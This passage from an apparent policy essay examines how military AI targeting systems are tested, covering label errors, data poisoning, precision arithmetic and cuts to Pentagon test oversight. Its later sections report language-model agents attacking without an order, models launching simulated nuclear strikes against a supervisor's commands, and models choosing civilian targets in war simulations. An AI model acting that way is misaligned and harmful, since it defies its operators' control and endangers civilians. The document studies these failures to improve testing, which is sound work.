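Training on only some vehicles from a given angle can cause a more dangerous error. In another of Shaya's tests, the network was trained on images of all 40 vehicles from a shallow angle and 30 of them from a steep angle as well. It recognised the other ten from the steep angle only 9.0 per cent of the time, compared with 22.4 per cent when it had seen no vehicle from that angle. In 89.5 per cent of the images it misidentified the vehicle as one of the 30, apparently because it had learned to associate the steep view with them. An army that photographed enemy equipment from every angle, but civilian vehicles from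 only some, could therefore make its model more likely to mistake a bus for a launcher. This is an inference, because Shaya's vehicles were all civilian, but the mechanism does not depend on what the vehicles are for.

There is less evidence from battlefields. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested an off-the-shelf model on 289 images of military vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The model correctly identified the vehicle's function in 81 per cent of cases in one video, 45 per cent in another and 88 per cent in the third. They attribute the differences to video quality, so even within one war, a model can perform well in some conditions and be wrong more often than right in others.

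Targeting errors can also come from the images that developers use to compare versions of a model. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon whose developers train it on many landscapes but check it only on temperate Europe. Each round of adjustment then favours performance in Europe, and performance may fall elsewhere, even in places that the training data covered. The argument has no experiment behind it in the paper, but it is a reason to record where the images used for checking came from, as well as those used for training.

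### Labels that come from past operations

Someone has to label what each image shows. For Project Maven, analysts and engineers reportedly labelled more than 100,000 images by hand for each type of object. Armed forces also have a cheaper source of labels in the records of their own strikes. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) describes how Ukrainian troops upload strike videos to DELTA, where specialists from Brave1, a government defence-technology programme, verify the results. Ukraine counted 257,264 drone hits in October 2026, about 8,300 a day.

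A verified hit shows that the drone reached the object its crew had chosen, but not that the crew chose correctly. If they mistook a farmer's lorry for an army lorry, the video still shows a clean hit, and an annotator may later label the lorry "enemy vehicle". Strike records also omit most of the objects that crews looked at and left alone, which a model needs as examples of what not to target. When the ministry announced Avengers Labs, it did not explain who assigns the labels or how many frames come from strike videos, so it is unclear how much these problems affect Ukraine's models.

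Sometimes the people involved never agree on the right label. In May 2021 Israel destroyed a tower in Gaza that housed the offices of the Associated Press and Al Jazeera, saying Hamas military intelligence was operating inside. Journalists who had worked there for years said they had seen no sign of it. Afina points out that if Israel trained a decision-support system on its record of the strike, the system would learn the official justification as fact, unless someone had also recorded the dispute.

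Software can influence labels too, because annotators often just confirm or correct a label it suggests. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compared labels that people gave with and without a suggested class. The suggestions swayed people towards the suggested class in some collections of everyday images, but hardly at all in a collection of street scenes. The paper suggests that the effect depends on how ambiguous the objects look. Grainy drone footage is highly ambiguous, so an army that uses an existing model to suggest labels for new training data risks passing on that model's mistakes in labels that annotators have approved.

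### What 100 wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 images, each labelled either "launcher" or "lorry", and 100 of the labels are wrong. A model that agrees with 950 of the labels would score 95 per cent, but its true accuracy could be anywhere from 85 to 95 per cent.

The model disagrees with 50 labels. Let k be the number of those 50 that are wrong. With only two classes, the model is right whenever it disagrees with a wrong label, which gives k correct answers. The other 50 − k disagreements are with correct labels, so the model is wrong there. There are 900 correct labels in all, and it agrees with the remaining 900 − (50 − k) = 850 + k of them. Its total number of correct answers is therefore

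(850 + k) + k = 850 + 2k.

If k is 0, the model has repeated all 100 wrong labels and made 50 other mistakes, so it is right 850 times. If k is 50, it is right 950 times.

A perfect model would agree with these labels only 900 times. A model that agrees with them 950 times must have repeated at least 50 of the wrong labels, but a buyer who picked the higher score would choose it over the perfect model.

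Models can learn to repeat wrong labels when the same people, following the same instructions, label both the training and the test images. If they all label lorries carrying long pipes as launchers, the model learns to make the same mistake, and the test counts that mistake as correct. In an experiment in *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025), researchers put the same errors into both sets, and the models still appeared to perform well with up to a quarter of the labels wrong.

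A larger test set also does not help if its labels have the same faults. With 1,000 images, the 95 per cent agreement with the labels is uncertain by about 1.4 percentage points either way because of chance alone. With 100,000 images, that uncertainty shrinks to about 0.14 points. But 10,000 labels are now wrong, and the model may be right on anywhere from 85,000 to 95,000 images, the same 85 to 95 per cent range as before.

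Better labels help, and experts could produce them by rechecking images using evidence the first annotators lacked, such as a second sensor or an inspection on the ground. They would need to check some of the 950 images on which the model and the labels agree, as well as the 50 on which they disagree, because the errors that the model shares with the labels are among the agreements. In a random sample of 200 agreements, the experts should find about 21 wrong labels if the model is right on 850 of the 1,000 images, and about half as many if it is right on 950.

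A label error rate of 10 per cent is high but plausible. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) cites a 2021 estimate that at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, and the highest rate it mentions is 10 per cent. Correcting the labels in two of those sets left the ranking of models unchanged. But when *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels in a test of whether models report objects that are not in a picture, some models dropped to the bottom of the ranking. An army can't know whether label errors have changed how its own models rank until someone rechecks a sample of the labels.

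### Labels that leave out civilian use

A correct label can leave out the fact that matters legally. Suppose two pickup trucks of the same make carry different loads, one mortar bombs and the other flour. If an annotator labels both "pickup", the model learns to find pickups. If three in ten pickups in a district carry fighters or weapons, a model that marked every pickup and nothing else would score perfectly on its test, but seven in ten of the vehicles it marked would be civilian.

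Splitting the "pickup" class into "military pickup" and "civilian pickup" works only if the images show the difference. When they don't, annotators have to guess, perhaps from the road the truck is on, and the model learns their guesses. It would be more honest to keep the label "pickup" and require other evidence of how people are using the vehicle before anyone nominates it as a target.

The Avengers classes vary greatly in how far a correct label settles a target's legal status. A Shahed drone has no civilian use, so a correct label largely settles its status. The label "infantry" settles much less, since it also fits soldiers whom the law protects because they are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Afina argues that training data would have to include local words and gestures of surrender as well as white flags and raised hands. An annotator who sees only one frame may miss a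 surrender if the soldier raises their hands a second later.

### Synthetic images without the mess of war

Armed forces usually have too few images of rare or secret equipment, so developers make more by rendering three-dimensional models or using image generators. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which adding simulated military vehicles to a small set of real images improved detectors.

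Detectors trained on synthetic images often do much worse on real ones. A rendered launcher may stand in full view on clean ground, while a real one is half hidden by trees and netting, with burnt-out vehicles and farm machinery nearby. The model was never trained to separate a launcher from such clutter. It may also have learned to recognise a rendering artefact that real images lack. Hofmeijer and colleagues list lighting, texture, hidden parts and unfamiliar distracting objects among the causes of the gap.

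Varying the synthetic images often helps more than making them more realistic, according to several studies reviewed by Hofmeijer and colleagues. Adding even a few real images can also improve the model a lot, perhaps because they correct shortcuts it learned from the synthetic ones, though researchers have not settled why. Hofmeijer and colleagues doubt that developers can completely close the gap between synthetic and real images, since nobody can simulate conditions they failed to anticipate. For the same reason, a model may pass a simulated test only because the simulation left out the same clutter as the training images.

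### Deliberate corruption

The errors described so far are unintentional, but someone can also tamper with training data to influence what a model learns, which is called data poisoning. An attacker might try to make the model worse in general or make it fail only in particular circumstances. The second kind of attack is harder to notice because it barely changes the overall accuracy score. If it affects the model's output for one image in 10,000, the score changes by at most 0.01 percentage points.

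The usual protections are controlling who can add or change data, recording where each item came from, and comparing samples with an independent source. Ukraine excludes companies with Russian ties from Avengers Labs. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to 12 British firms will train models there without the data leaving the platform. These measures protect the files, but they can't stop Russia from influencing what the cameras film, for instance with decoys that an annotator may label as real launchers.

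A locked platform can also prevent the buyer from checking the training data. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reports that Ukraine's then defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said partners would train models without direct access to sensitive information. If the sensitive information includes the images and labels, British testers can't recheck a sample of them.

### When legal duties reach the data

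Afina argues that the law of war already governs these choices. Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians in the conduct of military operations. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary defines "military operations" to include any activity that armed forces carry out with a view to combat. The article's more specific duties apply to people who plan attacks as well as those who decide on them. Afina concludes that precautions begin with intelligence collection and planning. If planners will rely on software, Afina argues, precautions must also cover how developers train and test it, so the state should require its contractors to remove errors from the training data and keep the data accurate throughout the system's life.

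Article 57 would limit this duty to what is feasible, which many states interpret as what is practically possible in the circumstances. Afina accepts that some wartime data will be unavailable or impossible to verify. A state that did everything reasonably expected of it would not break the law merely because errors remained.

Afina's argument is weakest where it extends Article 57 from planning an attack to developing a system. Someone who labels images years before an attack is not planning it, and most of Additional Protocol I, including Article 57, applies only once an armed conflict or occupation has begun. Afina shows convincingly that bad data can defeat later precautions. That gives a state a strong reason to check its data early, but does not prove that Article 57 requires the state to do so.

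Some duties bind a state during development. Parties to the protocol must carry out the Article 36 review while they are studying, developing or acquiring a weapon, and Article 82 requires them to have legal advisers available to commanders at all times. States must also respect the law and ensure respect for it "in all circumstances", though it is hard to derive anything as specific as an error rate for labels from such a general duty. None of these provisions mentions training data. The duties to verify a target, weigh the expected civilian harm and call off an unlawful strike concern particular attacks, so nobody can perform them years in advance.

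Afina's reading is strongest when development and fighting overlap. If Ukrainian military staff label frames this week to update a model that drones will use next week, they are plausibly carrying out a military activity with a view to combat, so the duty of constant care would cover their work. The reading is weaker for a British start-up that trains a model on the same frames for a future product, because Britain is not a party to the war and the firm is not part of Britain's armed forces.

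If a contractor skips cleaning the data to save money and the army never uses the model, the state may still have breached Article 57 under Afina's reading, but not under the narrower one. If the army does use the model and a drone crew strikes a bus, the choice of reading matters much less, because both require planners to do everything feasible to verify the target. If the planners knew that the training data contained no buses, they had to allow for that. If they did not know, investigators would have to ask whether they could have found out, which would depend on whether the developer had recorded what was missing.

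## What accuracy tests can show before a system is fielded

After developers train the launcher model, testers run it on images it has never seen and count its mistakes. Ashmore and colleagues explain that these images should come from a separate data set, which can include deliberately chosen hard cases. The result is usually a single percentage. A commander who sees only that percentage cannot tell how far to trust an alert, even if every label in the test set is correct.

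### What "90 per cent accurate" leaves out

Sensitivity is the share of real targets that a system flags, and specificity is the share of other objects that it does not flag. Testers can calculate both because they know what each object is. A commander who receives an alert does not know whether the object is a real target, and so needs the system's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct.

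Suppose a drone surveys 10,000 objects, of which 100 are lawful targets, and its detector is right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds. (The example pretends that an image can settle whether something is a lawful target.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other objects | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity, specificity and overall accuracy are all 90 per cent, yet only 90 of the 1,080 alerts are correct, or about 8 per cent. The other objects outnumber the targets 99 to 1, so a 10 per cent error rate on them produces far more alerts than the targets do. If b is the share of objects that are targets, the share of alerts that are correct is

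b × sensitivity / [b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity)].

In a test set that is half targets, b is 0.5 and 90 per cent of the same detector's alerts are correct. A supplier could honestly quote that figure, but it would be far too high for the survey. For 90 per cent of the survey's alerts to be correct, the detector would need a specificity of 99.9 per cent, flagging only 10 of the 9,900 objects that are not targets.

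Even after analysts check the detector's results, most of the objects they approve may not be targets. If analysts are also right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, they approve 81 targets and 99 other objects, so only 45 per cent of their approvals are correct. Analysts who look at the same blurred frame will probably make some of the same mistakes, which lowers the figure further. The detector would be far too unreliable for deciding what to attack, but it may still be useful for deciding where to look next, because it cuts the number of objects from 10,000 to 1,080 and misses only ten targets.

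Error rates are often published without stating which of these measures they refer to. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a +972 Magazine report on Lavender, according to which the Israeli system marked about 37,000 Gazans as suspected militants and officers put its error rate at 10 per cent. The Israeli military disputes parts of the report. If one in ten of the people flagged was not a militant, about 3,700 people were wrongly flagged. If instead the system wrongly flagged one in ten of the civilians it examined, civilians could make up most of the list.

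### Confident and wrong

Later stages of the targeting process may treat a recognition model's score as a probability. This is safe only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right. Testers check calibration by grouping the model's answers by score and comparing the average score in each group with the share of answers that were right.

A US Air Force test made public in December 2021 shows how far a system's confidence can exceed its accuracy. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that an experimental program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, but was 90 per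 cent confident. This was a spoken estimate with no sample size, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But with a gap anywhere near 65 points, a confidence threshold in a specification would not reliably screen out errors. On his figures, a rule to nominate anything that scored above 0.8 would have accepted the answers even though three-quarters of them were wrong.

Good calibration isn't enough either. In the drone survey, one object in 100 is a target, so a model that gave every object a score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not distinguish targets from other objects.

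### How many trials it takes to rule out a rare failure

Suppose a commander will accept an autonomous drone only if it attacks the wrong object less than once in 1,000 attacks. If testers see no failures, how many trials do they need to run to show that the drone meets this standard?

If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want that chance to be no more than 5 per cent, so that a system as bad as p would very probably have failed at least once. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

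n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 trials, testers need 2,995 independent trials without a failure. A limit of one failure in 100 requires 299 such trials, and one in 10,000 requires 29,956. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials is about three divided by the maximum acceptable failure rate.

Good systems often fail this test. A drone that fails once in 2,000 attacks is twice as good as the commander asked for, but has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. The testers could decide in advance to allow one failure, but they would then need about 4,740 trials. They can't validly rerun the test until the drone passes. A drone with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 passes about one time in 20, so a developer who quietly makes 14 attempts has a slightly better than even chance of a pass.

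Test images can easily fail to be independent of one another. Two minutes of drone video at 25 frames a second contain about 3,000 frames, but a model that recognises a lorry in the first frame will probably recognise it in the rest, so the video is closer to one trial than to 3,000.

The trials must also resemble the conditions of use. Suppose they cover 95 per cent of the situations the drone will meet, and it fails only once in 1,000 attacks there. In the remaining 5 per cent, perhaps in snow or at a port full of cranes, it fails half the time. Its overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 2.6 per cent, which is 26 times the limit. More trials of the same kind would never reveal this. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends testing decision-support systems under different operating conditions and telling users where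 they perform well or badly. For the drone, that would mean measuring a separate failure rate for snow, with its own 2,995 trials.

### An enemy chooses the conditions

An enemy, unlike snow, will try to defeat a recognition model. If the launcher model misses launchers covered with hay bales, and one test image in 50,000 shows such a launcher, the miss lowers the score by only 0.002 percentage points. But if enemy crews discover the weakness, they can put hay bales on every launcher, and a failure that barely affected the test score becomes the usual result. The formula treated each trial as a random draw from the situations the system would meet, and the enemy has since changed those situations.

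The army can retrain the model to flag vehicles carrying hay, but the model will then also flag farmers' vehicles. An enemy that disguises its vehicles as civilian ones therefore forces the other side to accept more missed targets or more false alarms, and the false alarms endanger civilians.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, points out that the opponent may be an intelligence service with the means to study a system, find its failures and trigger them. It cites experiments in which a few pieces of tape made image-recognition software read a stop sign as a speed limit. Testers can attack a system as an enemy would before it is fielded, and Kane and Chaudhry want them to do so again for each new version of a model. These exercises are valuable when they find a weakness, but testers can't calculate a failure rate from finding none, because a real enemy may be cleverer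 or have longer to try.

An actual war provides the most realistic test conditions, but by then the system is already in use. The American general Christopher Donahue said of Ukraine, "At the end of the day, this became our laboratory" (York 2024, in *NYT*). Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that governments unsure what their systems can do may even seek out conflicts to test them in.

### What published tests have measured

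Project Maven has the longest public record. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that after a week in its first combat trial in the Middle East, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. However, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the programme, reports that special operators in Somalia found the early software useless and disconnected it. They later found it helpful at times, but more than half of its detections were wrong.

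The two accounts may describe different places and versions of the software. They could also both be true of the same software, since a detector can be right about most objects while most of its alerts are wrong, as in the drone survey. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing what the 80 per cent was a percentage of.

Later figures show that a model's accuracy depends heavily on where it is used. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan had a 30 per cent rate in the Philippines, where people stood out against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine the software worked less well in snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

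The best-known comparison with people dates from 2024. York, citing Bloomberg, reports that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, with Maven's rate falling to 30 per cent in snow. Kane and Chaudhry attribute the 84 and 60 per cent figures to evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. York doesn't give the number of images or how often soldiers and Maven reported tanks that weren't there. If each had judged 100 separate images, the 24-point gap would be too large to attribute to chance, but with 20 images each, chance could explain it. The missing false-alarm rates matter more, because a system that misses tanks but almost never mistakes a tractor for one may be preferable for some uses.

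Those figures were still the most recent public test data on Maven in August 2026, according to Kane and Chaudhry. They describe software that is more than two years old, so they are poor evidence of how well Maven works today. The 2026 recognition tests by TNO and Shaya used other models. They show that the accuracy of research models still depends heavily on conditions, but a buyer cannot use them to judge how a fielded system compares.

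The US Air Force has released newer results for planning, which is a different task. In a 2025 exercise called DASH-2, staff officers and AI tools each worked out how to strike a given set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* reports that the officers produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, which is about 400 times faster per plan. Some of the AI's plans would not have worked, and the speed advantage would shrink quickly if officers had to check each plan by hand.

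### The case that AI finds more and harms fewer

Software can probably improve identification even when it is worse than a person at judging a single image. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. Many images therefore get no human attention, and for those the relevant comparison is between software and no review.

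If we take the 2024 figures at face value and assume that analysts have time for one image in ten, analysts working alone find 84 per cent of the tanks in a tenth of the images, or 8.4 per cent of all the tanks. The software searches every image and flags 60 per cent of the tanks. If analysts then examine only the flagged images and again recognise 84 per cent of the tanks in them, they find about half of all the tanks. This works only if the false alarms leave them enough time, and we cannot tell from the published figures whether they would. Still, the gain is large enough that the software's lower score per image is no argument against using it to direct analysts' attention. Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026) likewise notes that algorithms can exceed people in how much they search, though not necessarily in accuracy.

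Software can also detect things that people miss. Kraus recounts an American raid in which a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had spotted. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls Maven the clearest available example of software improving accuracy and reducing analysts' errors, but it offers no measurement of either. The study it cites for Maven's speed dates from 2016, the year before the project began.

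CSIS, which writes favourably about Maven Smart System, reports that about 20 people using it in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. This comparison measures productivity. It cannot establish CSIS's conclusion that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, because a small team could match a large one's output and make more mistakes.

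There is less evidence on civilian harm. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, without any help from Maven, a member of the Maven team wrote that they would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone cameras sooner. Another member, who had seen American forces strike their own side in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot". Both may be right, but neither ran the software on the footage to check. A sensible experiment would run it on recordings of past strikes that killed civilians, mixed with an equal number of sound strikes, and measure how often the software detects the civilians and how often it raises a false alarm.

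Even a good test result would not show whether fewer civilians would die overall. Kraus considers the net effect on civilian deaths unclear, partly because more efficient targeting may lead commanders to order more strikes. If software halved the share of attacks that hit the wrong people, but an army attacked three times as often, the number of wrong attacks would rise by half. Such an increase in attacks is realistic, since according to CSIS, Maven Smart System helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times as many as would have been possible without it.

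### Who does the testing in the United States

Suppliers test their own products, and the armed services test what they intend to buy. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees whether trials under realistic conditions are adequate and gives an independent judgement. Congress created the office in 1983 after failures that included rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. The director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress, so that a service that wants to field a weapon does not make the final judgement on whether it works.

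In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists posts by area that add up to 89 civilians in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. A letter of protest from Senator Warren's office (2026), citing the same audit, gives the fall as 126 to 30 and leaves out the partial recovery. That recovery was uneven, with the cyber team at nine posts instead of ten but the land-warfare team at five instead of 19.

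The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 over the same period, which GAO attributes to several factors, not only the staff cuts. But the remaining staff told the auditors they now cover more programmes, or programmes in fields they do not know well. The office also stopped using contractors from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that manages the Pentagon's raw test data, and staff could not access that data for about two months. GAO warned of a greater risk that troops will receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

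Kane and Chaudhry say the office has not adapted its methods to general-purpose machine learning models that change every few months. In practice, the Pentagon's Responsible AI Office has taken on much of the work, but it lost staff just as it began to write clearer test procedures. As a result, they argue, the Pentagon relies on suppliers' benchmarks, and no part of it can independently evaluate generative AI at the scale required.

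### The dispute over speed

Hegseth's order said the test office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of good weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. The order also promised savings of more than $300 million a year. Robert Behler, who ran the office during the first Trump administration, said the cuts would prevent it from meeting its obligations to Congress, CBS News reports. However, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) states that the office continued to ensure adequate testing.

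The case for fielding systems quickly has some force. Soldiers misidentified tanks 16 per cent of the time in the 2024 figures, so if a new system does better, each month of delay also means more deaths. But the improvement has to be shown. A National Academies study of AI testing in the Air Force notes that users will judge a new capability against how the system performed before AI, and that comparison is meaningless until someone has measured both.

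Several recent policies make that measurement less likely. One is a faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the test office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on this route, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more. GAO found concern that the services might use the route to avoid required tests. Another is the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which calls for adopting the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of release. It also set up a board that can waive testing requirements that are not in statute. A presidential memorandum in June made reliability one of its four aims, but according to Kane and Chaudhry it named no office to check for reliability and provided no money. Congress had by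 then authorised a testing sandbox and an evaluation team, but the Pentagon missed the deadlines for setting up both.

None of this proves that a particular recognition system reached troops untested. Kane and Chaudhry claim that nobody, inside or outside the programme, can say how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran campaign were correct. That is plainly true of outsiders, but insiders may have classified records that Kane and Chaudhry, as outsiders, would not necessarily know about.

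According to Warren's office, the Pentagon had also removed the test office's unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July 2026, leaving outsiders with less information. 24 Канал's *Пентагон закрив доступ до звітів про випробування зброї* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, attributes the removal to fear that enemies would use AI to exploit the data. That fear is reasonable, since an enemy would benefit from knowing that a model fails on launchers covered in hay. But it is a better reason for withholding the details of failures than for withholding everything, including whether anyone tested the system at all.

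Americans for Responsible Innovation wants suppliers to document their tests, training data and known failures before the Pentagon awards a contract. Kane and Chaudhry propose that universities and federally funded research centres compare models' recognition performance with that of human analysts on classified data. They would speed up security approval for new models but keep this test separate, which seems the better approach. The 18th Airborne Corps has already shown that such a comparison is possible. Thirty days would be enough to run a model on thousands of stored images if someone had already collected and labelled suitable ones, but trials with real operators, sensors and terrain would take much longer. Testers would have to complete about 100 of these trials a day to reach 2,995 in a month, and the next version of the model would need its own trials.

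## Testing whether AI systems understand orders and respect legal limits

An army could connect a launcher detector that has passed every recognition trial to a language model that receives orders and flies an armed drone. An officer tells the drone to hold on the launchers until the convoy is clear, meaning that it should wait and then ask for permission to attack. The language model waits until the last lorry has crossed the bridge and then attacks without an order, even though the detector recognised every object correctly.

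Agents, which are models that plan a series of steps and carry them out with software tools, can reinterpret their instructions at each step. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) points out that a drone flying between programmed waypoints can't misread an instruction in this way. An enemy can also influence what an agent does by planting a false report, even when the order itself is genuine. Developers can add a rule that the agent must consult a human before attacking, but according to *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026), that rule is also open to interpretation if a language model decides when it applies. Probasco and colleagues were already worried in 2024 about demonstrations in which one general-purpose tool analysed intelligence, proposed plans and sent commands to vehicles, with no clear boundary between tasks it had been tested on and tasks it hadn't.

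### Comparing what officers meant with what the agent did

In March 2026 Sahoo proposed a test for this kind of failure. A panel of military operators writes orders to redirect surveillance, authorise an engagement, change a mission or abort one. They word each order as they would in practice and record its intended meaning in precise operational terms. A second team prepares misleading conditions for each order, such as false intelligence reports or spoofed sensor data. The agent receives every order with and without these conditions, and evaluators judge how it interpreted the order from what it does next and, where available, its written reasoning.

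For the order about the convoy, the officers might record "keep both launchers in view, release no weapon, report when the last lorry has crossed, and await a new order". The agent would then fail if it attacked, however reasonable its explanation sounded.

For each of N orders, the evaluators assign a distance d, from 0 if the agent acted as meant to 1 if its interpretation was completely different. The score is

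1 − (1/N) Σ d.

If an agent gets d = 0.1 on nine orders and d = 1 on an abort order, its average distance is 0.19 and its score is 0.81. Sahoo leaves the pass mark to the agency buying the system, but suggests alerting commanders during missions if the score falls below 0.7. An agent that ignored three orders in ten and carried out the other seven perfectly would score exactly 0.7, so it would not trigger the alert.

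A longer test can make the failure even harder to see. With 99 orders at 0.1 and one ignored abort, the score rises to 0.891, although the drone is no more likely to stop when told to. Elsewhere in the proposal, Sahoo avoids this problem by taking the lowest of six measures of control, one of which is this score. The score itself should likewise be based on the worst result among the orders.

Choosing the distance d is also hard, and Sahoo lists it as an unsolved problem. A mathematical distance is the same in both directions, so mistaking "hold fire" for "fire" would count as equally serious as the reverse. But the first mistake can kill people the commander meant to spare, while the second may only let a launcher escape.

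A better pass rule would set a separate limit for each kind of order and a maximum d for every abort or hold-fire order, so that one clear failure would fail the system whatever its average. It would also require testers to report results under misleading conditions separately and to count false aborts, since a drone that always returned to base would otherwise score well on the abort orders. Testers would have to repeat the abort orders hundreds of times, because rare failures are as hard to rule out here as in recognition. A second officer should independently record the meaning of each order. If the two officers disagree, the order is ambiguous, and the agent should ask for clarification.

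Sahoo proposes a separate test for corrections, which divides the change in the agent's behaviour by the change the operator intended. Large corrections, including aborts, must score at least 0.9, so a drone that ignored an abort order and carried on would fail. But the ratio compares only the sizes of the two changes, so a drone told to turn back could score 1 by changing course just as much in the wrong direction.

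Neither test distinguishes an agent that misunderstood an order from one that understood it and did something else. Clearer wording might fix the first problem but not the second. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which language models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. It adds that there is not yet a way to verify in advance whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

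### What has been tried

Sahoo reports no trial of the interpretive test on a real system. The paper illustrates the wider proposal with invented scores for an imagined mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing.

Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment, reported in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*. They synthesised spoken orders in 11 regional accents, transcribed them with one program, and used a small language model to turn each transcript into one of 13 commands for a particular drone or team. Their best version got both the command and the addressee right in 70 per cent of orders with clean audio and 63 per cent with background noise. It usually got the command right (92 per cent with clean audio) but often got the addressee wrong, partly because transcription software writes "read" for "red"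 and "too" for "two". They also made the test harder by leaving the addressee out of about 15 per cent of orders, as an overloaded operator might.

The design also shows why armed drones need their own rules. Ameri and colleagues require the operator to confirm any critical command, including an abort, even when the software has recognized the command with high confidence. This prevents accidental aborts but delays real ones. Their measure of catastrophic failure counts only critical commands that the system carries out by mistake, so a drone that failed to respond to any genuine abort could still record no catastrophic failures. These choices may suit a survey drone, but the operator of an armed drone may have only seconds to cancel an attack that has become unlawful.

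In *OrbitTAMP* (2026), spacecraft engineers first decided what each command should achieve and then generated its wording from templates, without using a language model for either step. The evaluators therefore knew exactly what each command meant. But templates produce much tidier orders than a tired officer speaking over a bad radio link, so a military test would also need recorded speech.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to fund tests of whether decision-support systems follow their operators' intent, including under time pressure and when a crisis could escalate. They say the Pentagon has not yet written its standard framework for assessing AI models.

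### Counting unlawful choices in simulated wars

An agent that carries out every order as intended can still break the law if the order lets it choose the target. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured how often language models choose unlawful targets in a simulated air war. In each simulation, one model controlled six fictional countries, each of which chose up to three actions per turn for 14 turns. The 30 available actions ranged from sending messages to bombing, and five were attacks on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, with a third set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

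| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 |

Civilian strikes were a small share of the models' actions. Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions, and a program that chose all of them at random would have ordered about 42 civilian strikes. But the strikes were clustered. Gemini-2.5 ordered all 27 of its strikes in about five of its 30 simulations, and the other two models also averaged around five in each simulation that had any. A model with a low average can therefore still order several civilian strikes in a single simulation.

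The attacks also became more harmful as the war went on. Drinkall assigned each civilian or dual-use target an assumed number of civilian casualties based on past strikes, from five for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The casualty figures are rough because each comes from only three historical cases. A test that stopped after one decision would not have shown the rise.

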